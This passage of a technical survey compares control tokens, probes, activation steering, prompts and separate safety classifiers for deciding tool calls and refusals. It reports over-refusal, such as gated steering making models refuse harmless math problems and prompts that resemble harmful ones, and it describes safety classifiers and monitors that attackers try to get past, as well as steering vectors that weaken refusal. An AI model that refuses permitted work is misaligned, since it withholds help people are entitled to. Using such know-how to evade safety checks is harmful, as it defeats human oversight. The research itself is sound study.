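Gong and colleagues conclude that verbs like "write" mostly leave the default in place, whereas verbs like "discuss" suppress it. They broke down the outputs of layers 20 to 23 into 655,360 features and found that features more active on analysis requests contributed about twice as much to the gap as features more active on the other requests. Many of the analysis features push against the call direction, and one is associated with words such as "nowhere", "none" and "nothing". Switching off five of the suppressing features raised the call rate on analysis requests from 3.0% to 25.5%, while switching off random features had no such effect. Most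 of the suppression remained, so it must be spread over many more features.

The conclusion depends partly on the scale used. In one set of tests, the average call probability was 0.855 for neutral verbs, 0.999 for verbs like "write" and 0.008 for verbs like "discuss". The probability can't rise much from 0.855, however strongly a verb favours a call. As log odds, the three averages are about 1.8, 7.3 and −4.8, so verbs like "write" raise the log odds by 5.5 and verbs like "discuss" lower them by 6.6. These effects are nearly equal, though the comparison is rough because it uses the log odds of average probabilities. The analysis of features does suggest that suppression is the larger effect, by a factor of between 1.3 and 3.3 across the seven models, but verbs like "write" also push towards a call.

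The effect of a verb also depends on the tool. With the file-writing tool, "write" led to a call on all 100 test requests, while "review" led to a call on 4. When Gong and colleagues offered a tool for submitting reviews instead, "review" led to a call every time and "write" on 34 requests. The call token is therefore useful for classifying roughly whether the user is asking for what the tool does. But a request can match a tool the model doesn't need, such as when someone asks for 12 + 7 and the tool is a calculator.

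### Calls that don't help and calls that are missing

*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) uses the term "tool abuse" for a model's tendency to call tools when it could do about as well without them, for example by running a program to work out 1 + 1. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using 2,250 tasks at three levels of difficulty. Models can mostly solve the 750 easy tasks unaided, such as naming the capital of France. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on these tasks and Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482, nearly two per task.

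Models can also call tools too rarely. Chen, Siu and colleagues gave their 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model an optional search tool and questions about very obscure subjects. It almost never searched and answered 29% of the questions correctly. Sun and colleagues tested a Qwen3 model of the same size and found that it averaged 0.94 calls per task. The two studies used different tasks and prompts, which can evidently change how often nearly the same model calls a tool.

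The call token's probability seems to carry little information about the model's knowledge. Chen, Siu and colleagues sorted questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and the token's log-probability barely changed from the most obscure subjects to the most famous. Yet when they steered the model towards calling, the additional searches were mainly for questions about obscure subjects. On the obscure test questions, accuracy rose to 56% with about 1.1 searches per question. The model must have some information about the limits of its knowledge that the token's probability doesn't normally reflect.

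This is to be expected if the training examples contain a call whenever a suitable tool is available. For the probability to reflect whether the model needs the tool, the examples would have to contain a call only when this particular model can't manage without it.

Sun and colleagues tested the score as a control signal for Qwen3-4B. For the tenth of tasks with the lowest call probability, they started the model's reply with a statement that it could solve the task directly. For the rest, they started it with a statement that the model needed a tool. Accuracy was 86.7%, with 0.94 calls per task. Without these added statements, the model made just as many calls and reached 89.2%, so acting on the score lowered accuracy.

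Steering works better when the software writes the start of the tool call. The sentences about needing or not needing a tool only partly steered Llama models, but Sun and colleagues regained control by forcing the start of a tool call or a final answer. A call token has an advantage over a refuse token because the format allows little except a call after it, but it is difficult to know when to write the call token.

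### Need is different from usefulness

According to *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a good decision about calling a tool depends on both need and utility. A model *needs* help with a question if its own answer isn't good enough. A tool has positive *utility* if it improves the answer. The model may need help that the tool can't give, for example because the search results are irrelevant. A call can also make a good answer worse.

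They measured both by having each model answer every question once without the tool and once with it, then comparing the results with the model's own choice. One task was to describe 500 people, places and other subjects from real chat logs, with web search available. Another model scored the answers for factual accuracy. The table's column for random searches, calculated from the published scores, shows what the model would have scored by searching equally often but on randomly chosen questions.

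| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Own choice | Random searches | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72; 30% searched | 0.66 | 0.81; 61% searched |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80; 56% | 0.76 | 0.88; 51% |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82; 95% | 0.81 | 0.87; 60% |
| Gemma3-27B-IT | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80; 92% | 0.78 | 0.85; 59% |
| Llama3.2-3B-IT | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70; 100% | 0.70 | 0.83; 57% |
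| Mistral3.1-24B-IT | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70; 0% | 0.70 | 0.88; 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85; 32% | 0.85 | 0.94; 39% |

Llama searched every time and Mistral never did, so neither decided case by case. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B chose clearly better than chance. GPT-OSS-120B searched half as often as it should have, but it got most of the benefit of always searching with 30% as many searches. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as the best policy would, yet scored no higher than if it had never searched.

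The hindsight scores are too high a standard for a decision made in advance. They take the better of two answers to each question, and some of the difference between the answers is luck, which can't be predicted. Luck matters especially for GPT-5.5, because Wu and colleagues sampled its answers at a temperature of 1.

A closer look at GPT-OSS-120B shows how often a search made a substantial difference. Wu and colleagues sorted its answers into low, middling and high accuracy. When the answer without a search was low or middling, searching moved it to a higher group 44% of the time. When the answer was already high, searching moved it down 32% of the time. Overall, 58% of the answers stayed in the same group, about 31% moved up and 11% moved down. (The best policy searches more often than 31% because it counts any gain in score, however small.)

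Calling a calculator can also lower a model's accuracy, even though the calculator's output is always correct. On a set of school mathematics problems with very large numbers, Llama3.2-3B called the calculator on 97% of the problems and solved 2%. When Wu and colleagues limited the calls to 20% of the problems, it solved 14%. The model apparently couldn't write correct inputs for the calculator or use the results, so it did even worse with the calculator than without it.

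Wu and colleagues also asked the models in advance whether they needed help. The answers often didn't match actual need and didn't reliably predict whether a model would call the tool. GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help.

### Training the decision

One remedy is to fine-tune a model on examples of good decisions. Sun and colleagues first ran Qwen3-4B on the training tasks without tools. If it solved a task, they used its own direct answer as the training target. Otherwise, they used a full solution with tool calls. With 900 examples, accuracy rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, but the model still made about 0.95 calls per task. With 6,000 examples, it made 1.00 calls per task. Of the three models they trained on the smaller set, only Qwen3-1.7B substantially reduced its calls, by 18%.

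One reason may be that the token that decides between calling a tool and answering is only one of many in the loss. Giving it its own fixed weight, as *Thinkless* does for its control token, might help.

Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, reward the decision directly. Their model chooses whether to answer, call a tool, ask the user for missing information, or admit that it can't help. Chen and colleagues use a single answer token for all of these except calling a tool. Zhou and Zeng's model writes its choice as a label after some reasoning, so it needs no special token for the decision.

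They noticed that ordinary reinforcement learning on this choice makes the model confident in its mistakes. They measured confidence by the perplexity of the whole response, where lower means more confident. The perplexities of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5% before training and 70.2% after, so confidence became much less useful for telling whether a decision was right.

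Their method, TRUST, multiplies the reward for the chosen action by a factor c:

c = σ(m / 0.1)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and m is the average perplexity of the wrong decisions minus that of the right ones. If wrong decisions have a perplexity of 1.4 and right ones 1.2, m is 0.2 and c is 0.88. If the two figures are swapped, c is 0.12. The right action earns a reward of 3c and a clearly wrong one earns c. The rewards for format and for the content of the answer don't depend on c.

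The table gives the results on When2Call, which tests this four-way choice. Unsupported calls are those the model makes when it has no suitable tool, and false direct answers are those it makes up when it should have done something else.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Accuracy | Unsupported calls | False direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 41.5% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.5% | 5.7% | 24.8% |
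| TRUST | 80.8% | 17.8% | 5.1% |

Ordinary training almost eliminated unsupported calls, but the model made up more answers instead. TRUST reduced both kinds of error, and the perplexity overlap returned to 35.3%. Removing the factor c from the reward lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.5%.

It is less clear why it works. Zhou and colleagues define c to be the same for all the answers sampled for a question, so it can't raise the reward of one answer over another for being better calibrated, even though they describe it as a force that pushes right and wrong decisions apart. It only changes how much the choice of action counts relative to the rest of the reward. That choice counts least on questions where the model is confidently wrong, where a correction seems most valuable. The lower weight may keep training from pushing too hard on those questions and making the model overconfident in general.

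The method used to train single decisions can also affect performance in long sessions. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, the model scored 52.0% before this training. It scored 22.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning on single decisions and 49.6% with TRUST.

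## Whether a token does better than a probe, a prompt or a separate classifier

Chat models without a refusal token still refuse, and Joad and colleagues could induce refusals in them by adding a vector to the residual stream. If the decision a control token signals already exists inside the model, a developer can read it with a probe or change it with a steering vector, so retraining the model to output a token for it may not be worthwhile.

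### A token's score is already a kind of probe

The objection is partly right as a matter of algebra. Write h for the last layer's vector just before the reply. If only the refuse and respond tokens compete, the softmax reduces to

p(refuse) = σ((w_refuse − w_respond) · h)

where σ is the logistic function and each w is a token's row in the output matrix. A linear probe computes σ(w · h + b), which is the same formula with an added constant. The classifying half of a refusal token is therefore a linear probe on the last layer.

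Fine-tuning a model with a control token changes the hidden state h, which can make the decision easier to read, whereas a probe has to use what the model already computes. The token also enters the text, where it can influence the reply. However, a probe can read any layer, and a developer can replace it without changing the model.

*Chain-of-Tools* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a probe-based alternative to ToolkenGPT, which adds an output row for each tool to a frozen model. Before each word of the answer, a small network uses the model's last vector to score, from 0 to 1, whether to call a tool. If the score exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5, a second network turns the question and the unfinished answer into a vector. A third network turns each tool's description into a vector, and the software picks the tool whose vector has the largest dot product with the second network's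 vector.

Both methods in this table use the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2. The first two rows show how accurate the answers were, and the others show how often the method picked the right tool.

| Test | ToolkenGPT | *Chain-of-Tools* |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-XL, 4 tools | 18% | 19% |
| One-step arithmetic, 13 tools | 48% | 53% |
| Wikidata questions, trained on the dataset's own examples | 93.4% | 93.8% |
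| Wikidata questions, trained on examples by ChatGPT | 20.6% | 43.6% |
| 999 tools seen in training | 23.8% | 35.1% |
| 837 tools not seen in training | 0.0% | 10.4% |

ToolkenGPT can't choose an unseen tool, because that tool has no trained row. The 10.4% is too low for practical use but far above the 0.05% expected from guessing among all 1,836 tools. The right tool was among the top five 33.7% of the time.

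These results are better evidence about choosing a tool than about deciding whether to call one. The probe's clearest gains come from tests of tool selection, where it can use the tool descriptions. On the arithmetic problems, where the model also has to call a tool at the right moment, the two methods score nearly the same. Each method was run once, and the one-step test has only 60 questions, so the gap between 48% and 53% is about three questions.

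### Ordinary first words

A developer may not need a probe, because the first word of a reply often shows whether the model will refuse. *SDialog* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B Instruct, the word "I" has an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless ones, the most likely first word is "Here", with an average probability of 0.26. Howard and colleagues found that 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct opened with "I'm sorry, but I".

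*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) builds a detector for toxic prompts from the logits that Llama 2 7B gives to every token in its vocabulary at the first position of its reply. The detector is a logistic regression trained on those logits with about 5,000 labelled prompts. The model itself is unchanged.

Accuracy here is the area under the precision-recall curve. On the main test, a perfect detector would score 100 and random guessing about 7. The logit of "Cannot" alone scored 54, the full set of logits scored 91, and LlamaGuard, a separate safety model, scored 70. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the full set caught 42.5% of toxic prompts and LlamaGuard caught 5.3%.

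The comparison favours the new detector, since its training prompts came from the same collection as the test prompts. On a second collection, OpenAI's moderation service nearly matched it, scoring 97.6 to the detector's 98.2. Still, the gap between using one word and using all of them shows that an ordinary word is a weaker signal because it has other uses.

The ambiguity of ordinary words also weakens steering. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147, nearly always with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". These refusals are admissions of ignorance, so the results may not apply to refusals of dangerous requests.

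A probe on the last layer, read before the reply began, distinguished upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers. It was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier given only features of the question. This comparison is useful because a probe can score well just by detecting the topic or the year in the question.

Kazei passed the probe's direction through the model's output matrix to see what it represented. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of the word "as". The probe was mostly detecting the opening phrase the model was about to write, so it gave little information beyond the next-token probabilities.

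Kazei then pushed the model along this direction on 30 questions it had answered wrongly. At the strongest setting, every reply began with a refusal phrase, but only 30% were refusals. Writing the opening words into the reply without changing the activations gave about the same refusal rate. The model can easily follow an opening such as "As of 2024" with a made-up fact.

A refuse token should be a stronger cue for refusal than "As of", because a refusal follows it in every training example that contains it, while "As of" also begins many answers. In tests by Jain and colleagues, nearly all replies after a refuse token were refusals, although the model had generated the token itself.

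### Steering with a gate

A refusal vector added to every prompt also makes the model refuse harmless ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, therefore put a gate in front of it:

h′ = h + f · α · v

Here v is a refusal vector and α its strength. The gate f is 1 if the prompt's activations are similar enough to a second vector, which represents harmful prompts, and 0 otherwise. An automatic search picks the layer for this check and the threshold. (In some layers harmful prompts have the lower similarity, so the search also picks the direction of the comparison.)

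The gate classifies and the refusal vector steers, so together they do both jobs of a control token. In a Qwen 1.5 chat model, the method raised refusals of harmful prompts from 45.8% to 90.7%, and refusals of harmless ones only from 0% to 2.2%. It needs no fine-tuning, but it needs examples to build the gate. Lee and colleagues used 4,050 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless one. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several later methods of this kind, including one in which a probe switches on the control for refusals.

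The gate in conditional steering can fail badly on prompts unlike those used to build it. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that conditional steering reduced accuracy on two sets of math problems to 0% in every model tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gate classified most of the problems as harmful, so the model refused to solve them.

The usual tests can miss less obvious damage. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) took several models and collected 50 harmful prompts that each had answered. They used another model to write 19 harmful variants of each prompt and ten harmless neighbours, which keep either its structure or its alarming words. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with MMLU as a test of general knowledge.

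| Steering | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| Every prompt | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| Conditional | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| *AlphaSteer* | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

With conditional steering, the model's refusals of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones rose from about 3% to 29%. Its MMLU score hardly changed, so a test of general ability alone would have missed the problem. Conditional steering was still much better than steering every prompt. It caused fewer wrongful refusals in Mistral 7B, which answered 91.4% of these harmless prompts but refused only 67.5% of the harmful ones.

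The harmless neighbours resemble contrast examples. A low threshold for a single refusal token also caused many false refusals on those examples. The prompts and models differ, so the results don't show which method is more precise.

Steering can also change behaviour that the developer did not mean to change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were common and often lopsided. For example, steering towards A might strengthen B while steering towards B weakened A. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects.

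For refusals, similarity seems to matter much more. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that vectors for traits such as openness change how often a model complies with harmful requests. In five of six models, the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in this effect.

Careful tuning can limit the damage. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) removed refusals on politically sensitive topics from an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model still refused harmful requests and did nearly as well as before on general tests. They compared many settings and, among those that removed enough refusals, picked the one that least changed the probabilities of the model's ordinary answers.

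Training with control tokens can have side effects too, such as ToolGen's loss of ordinary language ability. This damage is the same whichever token the model writes afterwards, so a developer can measure it once, before release, but has to check each new steering vector or strength separately.

### A second model with its own errors

Control tokens, probes and prompts all depend on the model that writes the answer, so a request that fools the model can also get past them. A separate classifier has different weights and training data, so it may still catch the request. If two detectors each missed 10% of attacks and their errors were independent, only 1% of attacks would get past both. In practice their errors overlap, but adding a second detector still helps if it catches some of the attacks that the first one misses.

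A separate classifier is another model to run. Hu and colleagues estimate that it can add up to as much computation as the chat model itself uses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first system of this kind added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed by using two stages. A small classifier reads every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation and the small one uses a third of a unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, so making it more efficient saves the most compute.

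They therefore replaced the first stage with a linear probe on the chat model's own activations. The probe adds almost no compute because the model computes these activations anyway, and it gives a running score as the model writes. During training they averaged this score over a window of neighbouring tokens so that one odd token couldn't mark a whole conversation as harmful. The red flag token also carries this risk.

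The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. The two seem to pick up different signs of harm, and together they can be more robust than either alone. The finished system used about an eighth as much compute as the two-stage version without probes and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Human testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it and found no single method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

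This is the best evidence for the objection, because the probe worked at scale in a system facing determined attackers. But it doesn't show that a probe is better than a token, because no token was tested. Reading a harm token's score takes just as little compute, and that score could presumably replace the probe's in the first stage. The probe's advantage is that developers can retrain it whenever attackers change their methods, without retraining the chat model.

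### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest alternative to set up is a system prompt instruction on what to refuse. It needs no training or labels, and anyone can edit it. But it gives no dedicated score, so if the model refuses too much, the developer has no threshold to adjust and can only reword the instruction and test again.

Prompts are also a fairly weak control. Lee and colleagues tried to make a model refuse every subject except one, such as health. Conditional steering did this better than an instruction in most categories. The models they tested are from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones probably follow such instructions more reliably.

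Developers can combine a prompt with the other methods. Any instruction changes the logits of the first word, so those with access to the logits can build a score like that of Hu and colleagues.

### Tokens used only as labels

*Koa-decision*, a system developed mainly at Salesforce, uses control tokens only as class labels. The prompt describes each class and assigns it one of up to 500 reserved tokens. The model writes a single token, restricted to those assigned in the prompt, and stops.

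During training, the developers shuffle which token stands for which class from one example to the next, so the token for "cancel an order" in one prompt might stand for "book a flight" in another. With 30 classes, a model that ignored the descriptions could do no better than assign every token equal probability, and its loss couldn't fall below ln 30, or about 3.4. To get a lower loss, it has to read which token the prompt assigns to which class.

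Models trained without the shuffling memorised what each token meant and failed when the assignment changed. Shuffling teaches the model to use the description that the prompt gives for each token, so a company can add or redefine a class by editing the prompt, which isn't possible with ToolkenGPT's tokens. However, every class takes up space in the prompt.

Fine-tuning with the new tokens raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy from 43.3% to 62.7% on a benchmark covering 30 kinds of intention in conversations with video. GPT-4o scored 45.1% when prompted to reply with a class number, and 45.6% when software also restricted its output to valid numbers. Most of the gain probably comes from fine-tuning on the task rather than from the new tokens, since two older models with ordinary classification layers reached about 60.6% after training on data from the same benchmark.

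The tokens help more with speed than with accuracy. On requests to a customer-facing assistant, a 20-billion-parameter model trained with them was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the best of nine commercial models. Its median response time was 0.53 seconds, while the commercial models took about 1 to 4 seconds. An ordinary word that forms a single token would be just as fast, but it could also appear in the user's text. A label such as "100" may split into several tokens.

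### Testing the comparison by Jain and colleagues

Jain and colleagues compare refusal tokens with four other approaches. Their table includes control codes, which are tags in the prompt like those of CTRL, and model reflection, in which the model writes a reply and then judges whether it was safe.

| | System prompt | Control codes | Model reflection | Activation steering | Refusal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
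| Control at run time | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Benefits from training alone | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Distinguishes reasons for refusing | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Notification with each refusal | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Probability that a refusal is needed | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Adjustable refusal rate without retraining | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Refusal tokens are the only approach with a "yes" in every row, but that result depends heavily on the choice of rows and columns. The table leaves out probes and separate classifiers. Either of these, if trained on separate categories and combined with a fixed refusal message, would get a "yes" in every row except training benefits. The table also has no row for how much retraining each approach requires, where refusal tokens would do badly.

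The "no" for notification under activation steering is also doubtful. The paper cites Lee and colleagues as its example of steering, and software could easily notify users by logging each time their gate opens. The "yes" for distinguishing reasons is better supported. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that separate steering directions for ignorance and for safety change the reason a model gives.

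The entries for refusal tokens need qualification too. The model sometimes refuses without producing the token, so the token doesn't flag every refusal. Its probability also isn't very accurate. Jain and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.27 between the predicted and actual refusal rates, or 0.23 after temperature scaling. When they rescaled the predictions to the range of refusal rates the model can actually reach, the gap was 0.13, or 0.08 with temperature scaling. The training benefit is modest, and they suspect that its size depends on the model and the training settings.

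None of these studies includes a direct test, which would fine-tune one model on refusals with tokens and another on the same refusals without them. The second model would get a probe on its last layer and a fixed refusal message. If both caught the same share of bad requests at the same rate of false refusals, the token would classify no better than the probe, and its value would be in the written reply.

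### What a token offers and what it costs

A control token's probability gives a developer a score, and adding or suppressing the token changes the model's behavior. Without one, a developer who wants both functions has to build a probe, which only scores, and a steering vector, which only steers, and keep the two matched. The token also stays in the text, visible to anyone reading the logs, and doesn't require a second model.

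Once a model has a control token, setting a threshold on the token's probability or adding a logit bias to it requires access only to the next-token probabilities, whereas a probe or a steering vector requires access to the model's internal activations. Someone using a model through an API may not get even the probabilities, and would then have to rely on the system prompt or a separate classifier.

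The main drawback of a control token is that developers have to fine-tune the model, check that it hasn't lost other abilities, and do both again if the categories change. Refusals can be easy to label, because a developer who already trains on a set of refusals knows which examples they are. Labeling harm in the middle of a text, or whether a question needs a tool, takes more work.

A token therefore best suits a developer who already plans to fine-tune a model on such examples, since adding it then takes little more than two new vocabulary items. For a finished model, a probe is an easier way to get a score. A separate classifier is worth the extra resources when attackers are likely to fool the model.
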